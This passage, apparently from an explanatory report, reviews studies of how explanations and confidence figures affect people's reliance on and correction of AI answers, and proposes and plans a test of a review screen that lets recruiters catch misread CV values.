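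The positive result came from verbal logic questions like those in US law school admission tests. Eighty people, in four groups of 20, answered ten questions each. The AI answered six of the ten correctly.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Followed right AI answers | Corrected wrong AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Explanation from a language model | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
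| Explanation from an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| A probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The group with the language model's explanations was the only one to beat the AI's 60% accuracy. These people followed the AI more often when it was right and corrected it more often when it was wrong. The accuracy result is more reliable than the correction result, because Cohen and colleagues print the same test statistic for both, and one is probably a copying mistake. Even with these explanations, people left more than half of the AI's wrong answers uncorrected.

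Explanations are probably easier to check for the logic questions than for the visual puzzles. A logic question gives all the necessary information in words, so the reader can compare each step of the argument with the text. An explanation of a visual puzzle describes shapes and patterns that the reader may find as hard to judge as the puzzle itself. This is an inference, since the experiments also used different AI models and different people.

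By the same reasoning, a recruiter can check the explanation "Rejected for little experience" only if the relevant line of the scan appears next to it. Even then, the explanation may not describe what determined the score.

### Confidence figures on the screen

The evidence on confidence figures is mixed. In the diabetes study, Chen, Luo and Sra tested six displays, each with 18 people. One showed people the AI's confidence along with their own, and their accuracy improved significantly. Two others, meant to make people think harder by asking reflective questions or requesting feedback, brought no significant gain. The groups were small, and the researchers compared each group's answers with its own earlier ones, so the result doesn't prove that confidence figures work better than the other displays.

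Seeing probabilities didn't help people with the logic questions. In a second experiment with visual puzzles, people who saw the probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 16.2% for people who saw a language model's explanation, but the variation between the groups was just short of statistical significance.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated the score for a rule that doesn't require people to interpret the probabilities. The service accepts the AI's answer when its first choice is well ahead of its second, and otherwise uses the person's answer. This would have scored 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the people who saw the probabilities. The calculation reuses those people's answers, so the rule still needs a test on new cases. It suggests that using a confidence figure to decide when to ask a person may be more useful than displaying it.

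All these figures came from single models. In a chain, the last stage can report high confidence without accounting for an early stage's doubtful reading.

### A screen for the misread CV

These results favour a short, specific question over a display of all four stages. For the CV whose "11 years" the service may have read as "1 year", the screen could work like this:

1. The recruiter sees a strip of the scan that contains the line, with the question "Does this line say 11 years or 1 year?" The recommendation isn't visible yet.
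2. The recruiter chooses a reading, and the service reruns the later stages with it.
3. The recommendation appears with its main reason. The value behind that reason stays next to the strip of the scan.
4. A link opens the full record for anyone who needs to investigate further.

The service would ask the question only when the possible readings lead to different decisions, so it would miss a number that the text-recognition model misread with high confidence. Every rejection should show the value that counted most beside the part of the scan it came from, even when nothing seems doubtful. If the service misread "11 years" as "Experience: 1", the recruiter would see both side by side.

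None of the studies tested this screen. The evidence for each choice is as follows:

| Choice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Show the reading beside the scan | Inference. People did better with explanations they could probably check, but nobody tested image strips. |
| Ask about one doubtful value | Partly tested. Checking every step lowered accuracy in the fact-checking study, but nobody tried a single targeted check. |
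| Don't ask for ratings of the sources | Tested in the fact-checking study, where the ratings increased effort and lowered accuracy. |
| Hide the recommendation until the recruiter has read the line | Inference. Everyone in the fact-checking study answered before seeing the advice, so the study can't show whether that order helps. |
| Leave out the percentages | Inference from mixed results. The recruiter can usually settle the question by looking at the line. |
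| Rerun the later stages after a correction | Inference from studies of models, which found that partial corrections can do harm. Nobody tested it with users. |

To test the screen, researchers could plant misreadings in the transcripts of real CVs and run the later stages on them to produce recommendations. They would randomly show recruiters either the screen or the recommendation alone. Most of the transcripts should contain no planted error, because a screen that made recruiters suspicious of everything would help them catch more misreadings but also lead them to reject more good advice. The researchers would need to report both reliance ratios and the time recruiters spent on each CV.

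The experts caught 44% of the planted scores. If recruiters shown the plain recommendation caught misreadings at the same rate, an increase to 64% would be worth detecting. A trial would need roughly 95 recruiters per screen, each judging one planted misreading, to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase.
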